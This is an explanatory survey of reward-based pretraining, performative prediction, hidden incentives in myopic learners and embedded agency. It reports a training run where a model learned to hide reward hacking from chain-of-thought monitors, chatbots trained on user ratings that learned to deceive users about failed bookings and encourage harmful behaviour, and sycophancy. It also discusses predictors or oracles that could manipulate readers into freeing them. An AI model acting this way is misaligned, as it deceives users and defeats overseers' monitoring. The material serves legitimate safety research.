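The larger model's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after the later training, so RLP had mostly taught it early what it would have learned anyway. On one set of science scores, averaged over four sampled answers, the RLP model finished 2 points behind. The small model kept a larger share of its gain, with its lead over the model trained on the same tokens with the log loss falling from 5.2 points to 2.6.

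To limit computation, RLP scores only one token per document. The shorter runs took in 170 million tokens over 200 steps, and about 100,000 of those tokens received a reward. On 32 H100 GPUs, each step took 12.5 seconds, compared with 5.5 for SFT with the same batch size. To equalize computation, Hatamizadeh's team gave ordinary training 6 billion tokens of the same data, 35 times as many as RLP. Ordinary training reached an average of 38.0, and RLP reached 43.4. The comparison favored ordinary training because it treated generating a token as requiring as much computation as training on one, though generating takes about a third of the arithmetic. RLP did nearly as well on plain web pages, with 42.1.

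The trained model's average score passed the untrained model's 34.0 only when the limit on each thought was 1,024 tokens or more. With a limit of 64 tokens, it averaged 11.5.

RLP also beat RPT when Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran both on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same data and equal numbers of rewarded tokens. RLP scored 46.0 in math and 38.8 in science, compared with 36.7 and 34.4 for RPT. But Dong and colleagues designed RPT for a model that could already reason. A small base model rarely earns RPT's right-or-wrong reward, so it has little to learn from.

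Both methods still return to the corpus after each prediction. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) instead has the model write several tokens in a row, continuing from its own output, at points where it is uncertain. The reward measures how similar the model's internal states are for its own continuation and the true one. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) places RPT and RLP in a broader effort to move methods from later training into pretraining. Its own method, Self-Improving Pretraining, is partly meant to improve safety, because human text inevitably includes toxic and biased material that a model trained on the log loss learns to reproduce.

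### Rewards after ordinary pretraining

Developers more often use rewards after pretraining with the log loss. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) explain why this order can work by analyzing a simple task. The input is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A fraction p of the training texts include the running product after each number, and the rest give only the answer.

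Networks easily learn to write long solutions, but they would need an enormous number of examples to learn to answer in one step. A pretrained model therefore writes a correct long solution with probability p and otherwise guesses, with a 50 percent chance of being right. Its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5 percent when p is 0.25.

Choosing the most likely token at each step makes the problem worse. Every long solution starts with the first number in the list, and half the guesses match that number. After writing it, the model continues with a weight of p and stops with a weight of (1 − p)/2. If p is below 1/3, stopping is more likely, so the model always guesses and is right half the time. With lists of 50 numbers and p = 0.25, accuracy was still at chance after more than 10 million training examples.

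When the model writes many responses and is trained only on those with right answers, all the long solutions survive but only half the guesses, so each round doubles the odds of a long solution. A share of 1 in 4 rises to 2 in 5 after one round, which is above the threshold, while a share of 1 in 100 takes six rounds to pass it. In the experiments, accuracy went from chance to 100 percent after a small amount of reinforcement learning, and responses grew from 1 token to 50. Length was not part of the reward, but responses grew because the long ones were right more often. Reinforcement learning sometimes failed when it started before the model had learned the long solutions, and the argument rests on the assumption that the pretraining data contain good solutions.

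In other experiments, too, the results of the reward stage depended heavily on earlier training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on written reasoning, and then with rewards for solving puzzles. The pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and rewards rose faster in models trained on more games.

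*Diversity or Precision?* changes the pretraining objective by adjusting the log loss's implicit reward for the true token, which is 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives that token. At a probability of 0.2, this reward is 5. One variant raised it to about 5.5, which makes the model more confident in the true token, and another lowered it to 4.2, which keeps its predictions more spread out. In models pretrained on 500 billion tokens, the more confident variant did better after reinforcement learning on math, even though more varied predictions might be expected to help the model explore. All variants predicted text about equally well.

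### One action or thousands?

Much of the reinforcement learning done after pretraining uses questions with checkable answers, such as math problems with known solutions or programs that must pass tests. Dong and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward of one response to one question. Written this way, the problem is a contextual bandit, in which the question is the context, the whole response is the action, and the next question doesn't depend on the response. The model receives a score only for the response it gave, which is bandit feedback.

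With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, too many for any learner to try one by one. Learning is feasible because the model builds responses from tokens, and what it learns about one response carries over to others.

One can equally describe the same training as an MDP in which each token is an action and only the last one earns a reward. If the response y to question x gets a reward R, the policy-gradient update is

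R ∇ ln π(y | x) = R Σₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ).

The left side is the update for the bandit, and the right side is the update for the MDP without a discount. They are equal because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. A discount would make them unequal. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of 1,000 tokens would be multiplied by about 0.00004 at the start, so training would strongly favor short responses.

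The descriptions also stop being equivalent when the trainer scores parts of a response. If a proof goes wrong in its ninth line, the bandit update penalizes the first eight lines as much as the ninth. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reviews more precise methods. A *process reward* scores each step of the reasoning, but training a model to give such scores takes a lot of detailed annotation. Other methods assign rewards to individual tokens. CAPO has a language model find the incorrect steps and penalizes every token in them, while OREAL learns a score for each token so that the scores average to the final reward. If the model can search the web or run code partway through a response, the next state also includes the results, so the environment does more than append the model's tokens.

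The label "one-step problem" is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead such a model plans. In the bandit view, where a whole response is one action, the model is myopic, and training gives it no incentive to influence which question comes next as long as the questions come from a fixed set. Within a response, however, a reasoning token receives no reward by itself. Training reinforces it for its effect on the answer, which may come thousands of tokens later. RPT and RLP have the same structure. Each looks like a classification task with one answer per text, but the model makes a long sequence of decisions to produce each answer.

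### Written reasoning as part of the action

When a model learns from a corpus, every position has a correct token, including positions within any reasoning the corpus contains. A reward on the final answer provides no labels for the reasoning. Tsilivis and colleagues could check every step in one version of their experiment because each list of numbers has only one correct long solution. Math problems and programming tasks have many correct solutions, so the usual reward checks only the result. Training then reinforces any reasoning that makes a rewarded result more likely, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached that result.

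If the reward also depends on what the reasoning contains, training will change the wording of the reasoning directly. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 when its program passes the tests. It can try to solve the problem, which works 40 percent of the time, or use a shortcut that always works, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs. The trainer subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut. The average reward is then 0.4 for trying to solve the problem, 0.5 for using the shortcut and mentioning it, and 1 for using the shortcut without mentioning it. Without the penalty, the reward for using the shortcut would be 1 whether or not the reasoning mentioned it, so the reward would not favor hiding it.

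Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

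If these measures all track the same hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. The number discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80, much less than the drop in hacking words suggests. Someone who searched the reasoning for those words would have wrongly concluded that hacking was becoming less common.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, presumably to the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run. The inference is reasonable, though it rests on one pair of runs.

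Even if training doesn't penalize a model's reasoning, that reasoning may not stay informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, and how much it can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control, and better pretraining improves what the model can do without writing. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers can also miss the change. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures such control did not exist yet.

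## What happens when predictions change the data that follows?

A forecaster whose predictions influence events can lower its loss by predicting more accurately or by making the events easier to predict. The classification MDP rules out the second way, because the next image and its label do not depend on the classifier's answer. Many real forecasts do influence outcomes. If a bank's model rates an applicant as a bad risk, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Whether training pushes a system to exploit such influence depends mainly on how the training updates treat the outcomes.

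### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the subject its name and its standard definitions. In *performative prediction*, the forecast influences the outcome it forecasts. Perdomo and his co-authors replace the fixed distribution D of supervised learning with D(θ), the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

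PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where the example z comes from D(θ).

The parameters appear in both the loss and the distribution. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model evaluated on the data it brings about. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model brings about, so retraining it on those data would give the same model.

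Suppose a forecast q makes an event happen with probability

f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q.

The event could be a shortage of flour, which becomes more likely when shoppers hear that one is coming. The loss is the squared error, as in the Brier score. The expected loss is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)) = 0.2 + 0.2q².

The first term on the left measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. A self-consistent forecast satisfies q = 0.2 + 0.4q, which gives q = 1/3, but the forecast with the lowest loss is q = 0.

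| Forecast | Actual probability | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The optimal forecast gives the event a probability of zero, even though the event then happens 20 percent of the time. This forecast makes the event rarer and so less uncertain, which improves the score more than the forecast's error lowers it.

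The distortion can also go upward. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast. The stable forecast is 0.625. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 0.667, but the coin then lands heads 63 percent of the time. Pushing the probability away from fifty-fifty, in whichever direction is easier, lowers the squared error.

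### When retraining converges

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. In *repeated risk minimization*, they deploy a model, collect the data that follow, deploy the model that best fits those data, and repeat. In the flour example, each round sets the forecast to the frequency that the previous forecast produced. If the first forecast is 0, the next four are 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and 0.325, and the sequence approaches 1/3.

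Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the model's influence, the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In the flour example ε is 0.4, and the distance to the stable forecast is multiplied by εβ/γ = 0.4 in each round.

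Retraining can fail if any of these conditions doesn't hold. Suppose a navigation app forecasts whether a road will be blocked (1) or clear (0). When the forecast is below one half, enough drivers take the road to block it, and otherwise it stays clear. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to settle even when predictions have only a tiny effect on the data. Neural network losses generally lack the required curvature in their parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

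Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss changes with the data. In the flour example, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.33. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can still have a much higher performative risk than the best one, and works out when it is practical to minimize that risk directly. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a wider range of problems.

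A model can have low loss and still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a grocer orders exactly as many loaves as a model forecasts, so the store can't sell more than the forecast. If customers want 100 loaves and the forecast is 50, the store sells 50 and leaves half the demand unmet. The forecast still matches sales exactly, and it is both stable and optimal.

To find out whether a model has this kind of influence, one has to compare what happens under different predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests that do this. It also cites research in which a model produced more false positives when people relied on it too heavily and it trained on cases it had already made predictions about. Data from current users may also misrepresent the wider population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a worst case in which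 the people in the training sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. It finds a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning about it from data.

### Labels and rewards can push in opposite directions

A label and a reward move a classifier's parameters in the same direction on average when the data is fixed, but they may not when predictions are performative. Suppose the flour forecast currently gives a shortage a probability of 0.2, and this forecast leads to a shortage 28 percent of the time.

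A learner that trains on labels moves its forecast toward each outcome, as if the forecast had no effect on it. When the forecast is 0.2, the outcomes average 0.28, so the forecast rises, and it keeps rising until it reaches 1/3. A learner that trains on rewards tries forecasts slightly above and below 0.2 and reinforces those with lower losses. Lower forecasts make the shortage rarer, which reduces the average loss, so the forecast falls toward 0.

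The slopes show the same thing. With the outcome held fixed, the average slope of the loss is 2(q − f(q)) = 1.2q − 0.4, which is −0.16 at q = 0.2. If the outcome responds to the forecast, the slope is 0.4q, or +0.08. Training moves against the slope to lower the loss, so from q = 0.2 the first learner raises its forecast and the second lowers it. Setting the discount factor to 0 would not change this, because the forecast affects its own outcome as well as later ones.

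Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning or a contextual bandit, but that this loses much of the structure that makes the problem tractable. As the example shows, the recasting also usually replaces a method that finds the honest forecast with one that finds the best-scoring forecast.

Choosing a different strictly proper scoring rule doesn't always fix this. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast isn't honest, even when only one honest forecast exists. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, a best-scoring forecast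 that gives every outcome nonzero probability is almost never honest.

For forecasts scored by squared error, they prove that the best-scoring forecast's error is at most the strength of the influence times its distance from equal probabilities. In the flour example, the bound is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is exactly the error of the forecast of 0. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, the Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it led to averaged 0.10.

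For events with two outcomes, suitable scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes, but they are impractical. With the influence in the flour example, such a rule would have to penalize a small misstatement about 110 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2 to keep the error to about one percentage point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a narrower model with two outcomes and the possibility of audits.

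### Hidden incentives in myopic learners

A prediction can also change later data without affecting its own outcome. A learner that minimizes only its current loss would seem to have no reason to exploit this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether that is true in practice. The paper's term *auto-induced distributional shift* means a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. Such a change isn't always bad. For example, a collision warning is meant to make the driver brake and so prevent the collision it predicted.

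Krueger and his co-authors call an incentive *present* if a behavior would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* a revealed incentive if it actually shows the behavior, but it may lack the data or ability to do so. For example, a news recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. This incentive is present, but it stays hidden if training never connects a recommendation with who visits later. The recommender may still drive readers away by accident, because hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behavior.

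They built two small tests in which a myopic learner should ignore a chance to improve its future results. In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of 0. Guessing 0 for both is best at any single step, but guessing above 0.5 for the first number removes all the noise from the second at the next step. If both have a variance of 1, always guessing 0 gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first number raises its error from 1 to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it accepts a higher error now to reduce its error later.

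The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't see:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means a supposedly myopic agent is giving up present reward for future reward.

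Ordinary training almost always passed both tests because its updates don't include the later benefit. In the supervised test, gradient descent moves each guess toward the current target. In the dilemma, the policy gradient credits each action only with its immediate reward.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common method for tuning learning rates. It trains many learners in parallel and, after every T steps, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Learners now often failed, especially with large populations and short intervals between replacements. Each learner's own updates were as myopic as before, but the copying favored actions with delayed benefits. A learner that has been cooperating is in a better position at the end of the interval, so it scores well and is copied.

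Failures occurred even with T = 1, when copying depends on the reward from only one step. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 at once, so the method copies it. At the next step, its earlier defection reduces its reward to −1/2, less than the cooperators' 0. A learner's current policy is correlated with its previous action, so selection on current rewards also favors good previous actions. To separate this effect from the length of the interval, the researchers replaced the copying with a policy gradient on the total reward over T steps. That version failed only when T was above 1.

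*Q-learning*, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate, could fail the test just because its successive actions were correlated. The tested version had a discount factor of 0, had no population, and chose a random action one time in ten. Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating whatever the previous action was. But the learner doesn't observe the previous action, so it averages each action's rewards across the different previous actions. Most of its defections followed defections and earned −1/2, while most of its cooperations followed cooperations and earned 0. This can make cooperating look about as good as defecting.

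In 10 of 30 runs, the agent failed to learn to defect and mostly cooperated, with both estimates hovering around −0.07. Longer runs of 50,000 steps didn't end this. The failure occurred only when the agent started with a made-up memory of defecting after a defection and began as if it had just cooperated. Without this contrived start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it doesn't suggest that Q-learning commonly fails in this way.

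### The recommender simulation and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the reader will click, and the site puts one article at the top. Readers become more interested in the topic they are shown. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return than those who don't. The researchers compared 20 learners with and without population-based copying, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times.

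With copying, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests and the mix of visitors to the site changed faster. Readers' interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The extra shift appeared only among learners above 60 percent accuracy. At lower accuracies, copying was associated with less shift than ordinary training. The influence is built into the simulation, so the results can't show that real recommenders change their readers, but they do show that selecting for accuracy can increase a change that ordinary training also causes.

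Their remedy was *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then raises the score of the rival that takes its place. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning agent now passed the test. With only ten learners and an interval of one step, however, cooperation was still as high as 20 percent.

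In the recommender simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift when combined with copying, and without copying it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping doesn't suit this simulation, because the readers in different copies become different and a learner that moves between them faces a new task each time. This is a serious limitation for real products, because companies don't have many identical groups of users who stay alike while different models influence them.

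Later work on recommenders tried to control the influence directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model of how users' preferences change and used it to estimate a recommender's effects before deployment. They then penalized shifts outside a range they considered safe, such as the shifts that would have happened without the recommender. The method worked in simulation, but someone still has to decide which shifts are acceptable.

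### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can influence those ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. In each round, training made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then held the next conversations.

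| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful choice | A pleasant short-term experience after making it | To leave out the drawbacks |
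| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The conversations were one or two turns long, so the model didn't need a long horizon to learn any of this. In the therapy-style and political conversations, a response affects only its own rating. The advice case is closer to auto-induced distributional shift because the response changes what the user does, which changes the ratings later in the conversation. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Harm didn't increase significantly, but training was unstable, so this result is little evidence of what better long-horizon methods would do.

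In one version of the therapy-style conversations, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were easily led. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving most of the others appropriate advice. This follows from the reward, because a model that can tell the two groups apart gets the best ratings by giving each group what it likes. On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, a model trained this way scored no worse than the original.

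Two safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved scores on the safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behavior in the therapy-style conversations, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

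Because the users were simulated, it is hard to know how often this would happen with real ones, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setup unrealistic. But the mechanism doesn't depend on their particular training method, since they saw similar results in early experiments with a variant of expert iteration, in which a model learns by imitating its own best-rated responses. Such training can use an ordinary supervised loss. The incentive comes from the ratings, which determine which responses become labels.

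Companies already run a similar loop with real people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that Meta trained to increase engagement. After launch, Meta trained each new version partly on conversations with earlier ones and tested it on live users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4 percent on a measure of how much active users used the product.

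The training scored only the final reply and kept the earlier conversation fixed. But the week-long test also captured how earlier replies affected whether people came back. This resembles Krueger's setup, in which a myopic inner loop runs inside a selection process that responds to longer-term effects. Choosing among a few versions is, however, much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best of a large population. The report gives no measurements of whether the chatbot changed what its users wanted.

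The data appears to have changed between versions. A model that Meta trained in September 2024 to predict annotators' preferences was right on 72.5 percent of comparisons from that month's batch but on 56 to 58 percent of those from later batches. Guessing would be right on 50 percent. The chatbot's influence could explain the drop, but changes in the product or its users could explain it equally well. In another test, training on conversations with the latest model instead of earlier models raised the same engagement measure by 10.6 percent.

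Version 12 shows that live tests can catch one kind of error. Its responses beat its predecessor's in 70.7 percent of comparisons scored by a reward model for user conversations, but in the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The developers concluded that they had pushed too far into responses the reward model couldn't score accurately, and they later kept such win rates below 65 percent. The live test caught the error because it measured engagement, the real target. It wouldn't catch a version that raised engagement by making people dependent on it.

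A chatbot's flattery doesn't prove that it learned from its users' reactions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, after each training stage of three open models. Training on preferences between responses raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models were already at least 92 percent as sycophantic as they were after preference training. One model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 82 percent of the time after preference training and 94 percent after a further stage that rewarded checkable answers.

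These results don't contradict Williams and colleagues, because the open models were trained on fixed preference datasets rather than on ratings from users whom the model could influence as it changed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimization increases sycophancy when flattering responses are overrepresented among high-reward responses, a condition that can hold in one dataset but not another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can also amplify agreement when the feedback comes from automated graders that express supportiveness as validation or deference.

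### Would a pure predictor steer events?

Before these experiments, people worried about advanced AI had asked what happens when a system that only makes predictions changes the data that follows. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a machine built to predict as accurately as possible, which could end up interfering with the world in several ways. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them and they rise. It could favor predictions that make people's lives more regular. If several forecasters compete inside it, one might gain by causing a surprising event that only it had predicted, much as a chief executive could profit by betting against the company and then ruining it.

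Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had already proposed a design that removes the incentive. An *oracle* is an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. They assume the worst, an extremely capable oracle that knows some answer that would manipulate its readers into setting it free. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody has seen yet.
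2. With a small probability, an *erasure event* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world no longer influences the reward.

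The drawback is that the answers people read may be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, the profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 without a public forecast, the network correctly learned to predict 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A self-consistent forecast, one that comes true when published, would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

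The method also needs questions whose answers a machine can score without human help, and it learns only from the rare hidden answers. After an erasure, people must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on the answer they read from the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers. The paper also points out that someone who asks about future dangers usually wants a prediction that will prevent itself from coming true.

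Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. People read its answer before the outcome occurs, so the answer can still be a self-fulfilling prophecy. The oracle also has to be myopic, because a sequence of answers could be dangerous even if each is safe on its own.

A common reply to the worry is that no special design is needed, because ordinary training is myopic and gives a predictor no incentive to steer. Oesterheld and colleagues make this argument carefully. If training improves the forecast while holding the outcome probabilities fixed, then repeats this with new outcomes, it leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, but it doesn't select among them for a better score. In the flour example, training this way on labels leads to 1/3, whereas training on rewards leads to 0.

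The reply is right about that kind of update, but the word "myopic" is too broad. A discount factor of 0 doesn't rule out an incentive to influence outcomes, since a forecast can affect its own outcome. A supervised loss doesn't rule it out either if developers keep whichever version scored best in use, because the score then includes the effects of each version's forecasts. In Krueger's tests, that kind of selection made learners with entirely myopic updates behave non-myopically. The argument is safest when the outcomes were settled before anyone could read the forecast, as in pretraining on existing text.

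The effect of predictions on later data also depends on what the trained system does internally. Oesterheld and colleagues' results about dishonest forecasts assume a forecaster that knows its influence and chooses its forecast to maximize its expected score. Training on labels doesn't reward such planning, but this doesn't rule out a network learning to do it. A predictor also doesn't need a detailed model of itself to make a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor with only a rough outside view of itself, and argues that believing very accurate predictors exist could be enough.

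Even an honest predictor can determine what happens if several different forecasts would each be accurate once published. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all be accurate. Under their formula, repeated retraining that starts below 60 percent ends at 10 percent, and retraining that starts above 60 ends at 90, so the starting point could decide whether the bank survives. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both results. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest that one could try to use such a predictor only where there is a single self-consistent forecast and its outcome is desirable.

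## What does the interface assume about where the agent ends?

In the flour example, the forecast affects the world only because people read it. The agent-environment interface assumes that every agent affects the world only through its outputs. It also assumes that the agent's computation happens outside the environment, that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to the policy behind them, and that the reward comes from a source the agent can't alter. Supervised learning mostly makes the same assumptions implicitly, and real systems can violate each of them.

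### An agent outside its world

The states of the classification MDP are images. They don't include the classifier's parameters or the computer it runs on, so nothing that happens in the MDP can damage either. This omission is harmless when the task is classifying digits, but it matters if a model predicts which servers in a data center will overheat and runs on one of them. When that server overheats, the model stops, and the operators get no warning about the others. In the MDP for this task, the policy outputs a prediction at every step, so its expected reward doesn't reflect this failure. A test on stored temperature records would miss it too, because the testers would run the model on a working computer.

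AIXI has the same gap. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. Its actions depend on what it observes, but it assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They repeat a common comparison with a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. An *embedded agent*'s body and computation are part of the environment it acts on. AIXI can't represent itself this way, because its hypotheses are computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable.

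The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions too. AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only its *percepts*, meaning observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, *joint AIXI*, which uses one universal mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. Joint AIXI then plans using the probabilities this mixture assigns to percepts. People had usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it.

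It can fail in a very simple environment, one that returns each action bit as the reward, so that eₜ = aₜ. For some action sequences, the joint mixture's probability for the copied bit falls below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely often, so the probability it gives to the whole run of copies shrinks to 0. AIXI's own mixture includes the copying environment as a hypothesis with a fixed weight, so the probability it gives to the run stays above a fixed level, whatever the actions.

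The proof adapts a result that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane developed with supervised learning in mind. They consider a sequence in which some bits are inputs and others are labels, and the inputs may be much harder to predict than the labels. A universal predictor of the whole sequence can fail to learn the labels even when each one equals its input. Most classifiers model only the label given the input, much as AIXI models only the percept given the action.

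Wyeth and Hutter's positive result is that joint AIXI's predictions converge to certainty in every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions. This depends on a small correction, which divides the mixture's probabilities for the next bit by their sum. The sum can be less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If the mixture gives 0.6 to the right bit, 0.01 to the wrong one, and the remaining 0.39 to no further output, the correction raises the probability of the right bit to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

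Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave. The proof lets an adversary choose the uncomputable action sequences that defeat joint AIXI, but joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. The repair is also partial, because joint AIXI predicts a record of its actions but still computes its policy outside the world it predicts.

### Agents that belong to their own hypotheses

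Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent that uses one can include itself among its hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applies the idea to several agents that model one another. The "grain of truth" is the game-theoretic condition that each agent gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. The paper constructs a class of policies large enough to meet this condition. Agents that act on hypotheses drawn at random from their current beliefs then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain much by changing its policy alone.

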